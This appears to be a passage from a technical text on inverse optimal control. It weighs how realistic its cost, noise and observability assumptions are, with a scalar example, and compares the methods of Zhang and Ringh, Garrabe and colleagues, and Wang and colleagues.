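A quadratic cost is reasonable for a machine that stays near a set point, such as a hovering drone. It cannot represent obstacle avoidance, which requires high costs at particular places. A weighted sum of known features is more flexible, and may be exactly right if an engineer designed the controller to minimise such a sum. For a human expert, the researcher has to guess the features. Features for the cost-to-go are even harder to guess, because the cost-to-go depends on the dynamics as well as the cost. Linear-quadratic systems are an exception,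 since their cost-to-go is always quadratic.

The assumptions about transitions are more realistic. A robot acts only through its motors and cannot choose disturbances such as gusts of wind. Physics provides good models of free movement, though poorer ones of slipping and contact. The noise must also have the assumed form, and in human movement it grows with the force applied rather than staying constant. Suppose that in the scalar example, with q = 1 and ρ = 2, the effect of each control has a variance equal to half the square of that control. The best gain is then −0.43 instead of −0.5, and an observer who assumed constant noise would estimate q/ρ as 0.31 instead of 0.5.

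Complete records of the expert's decisions are common only for robots that the researcher operates, and someone usually knows the cost for those already. A camera filming a person or another company's machine records positions but not controls, such as muscle commands or motor torques. Zhang and Ringh's method can work without the controls if the system is linear and the observations cover the whole state, including velocities. Garrabe and colleagues' method needs the controls, and Wang and colleagues leave unmeasured controls, partly observed states and unknown dynamics to future work.
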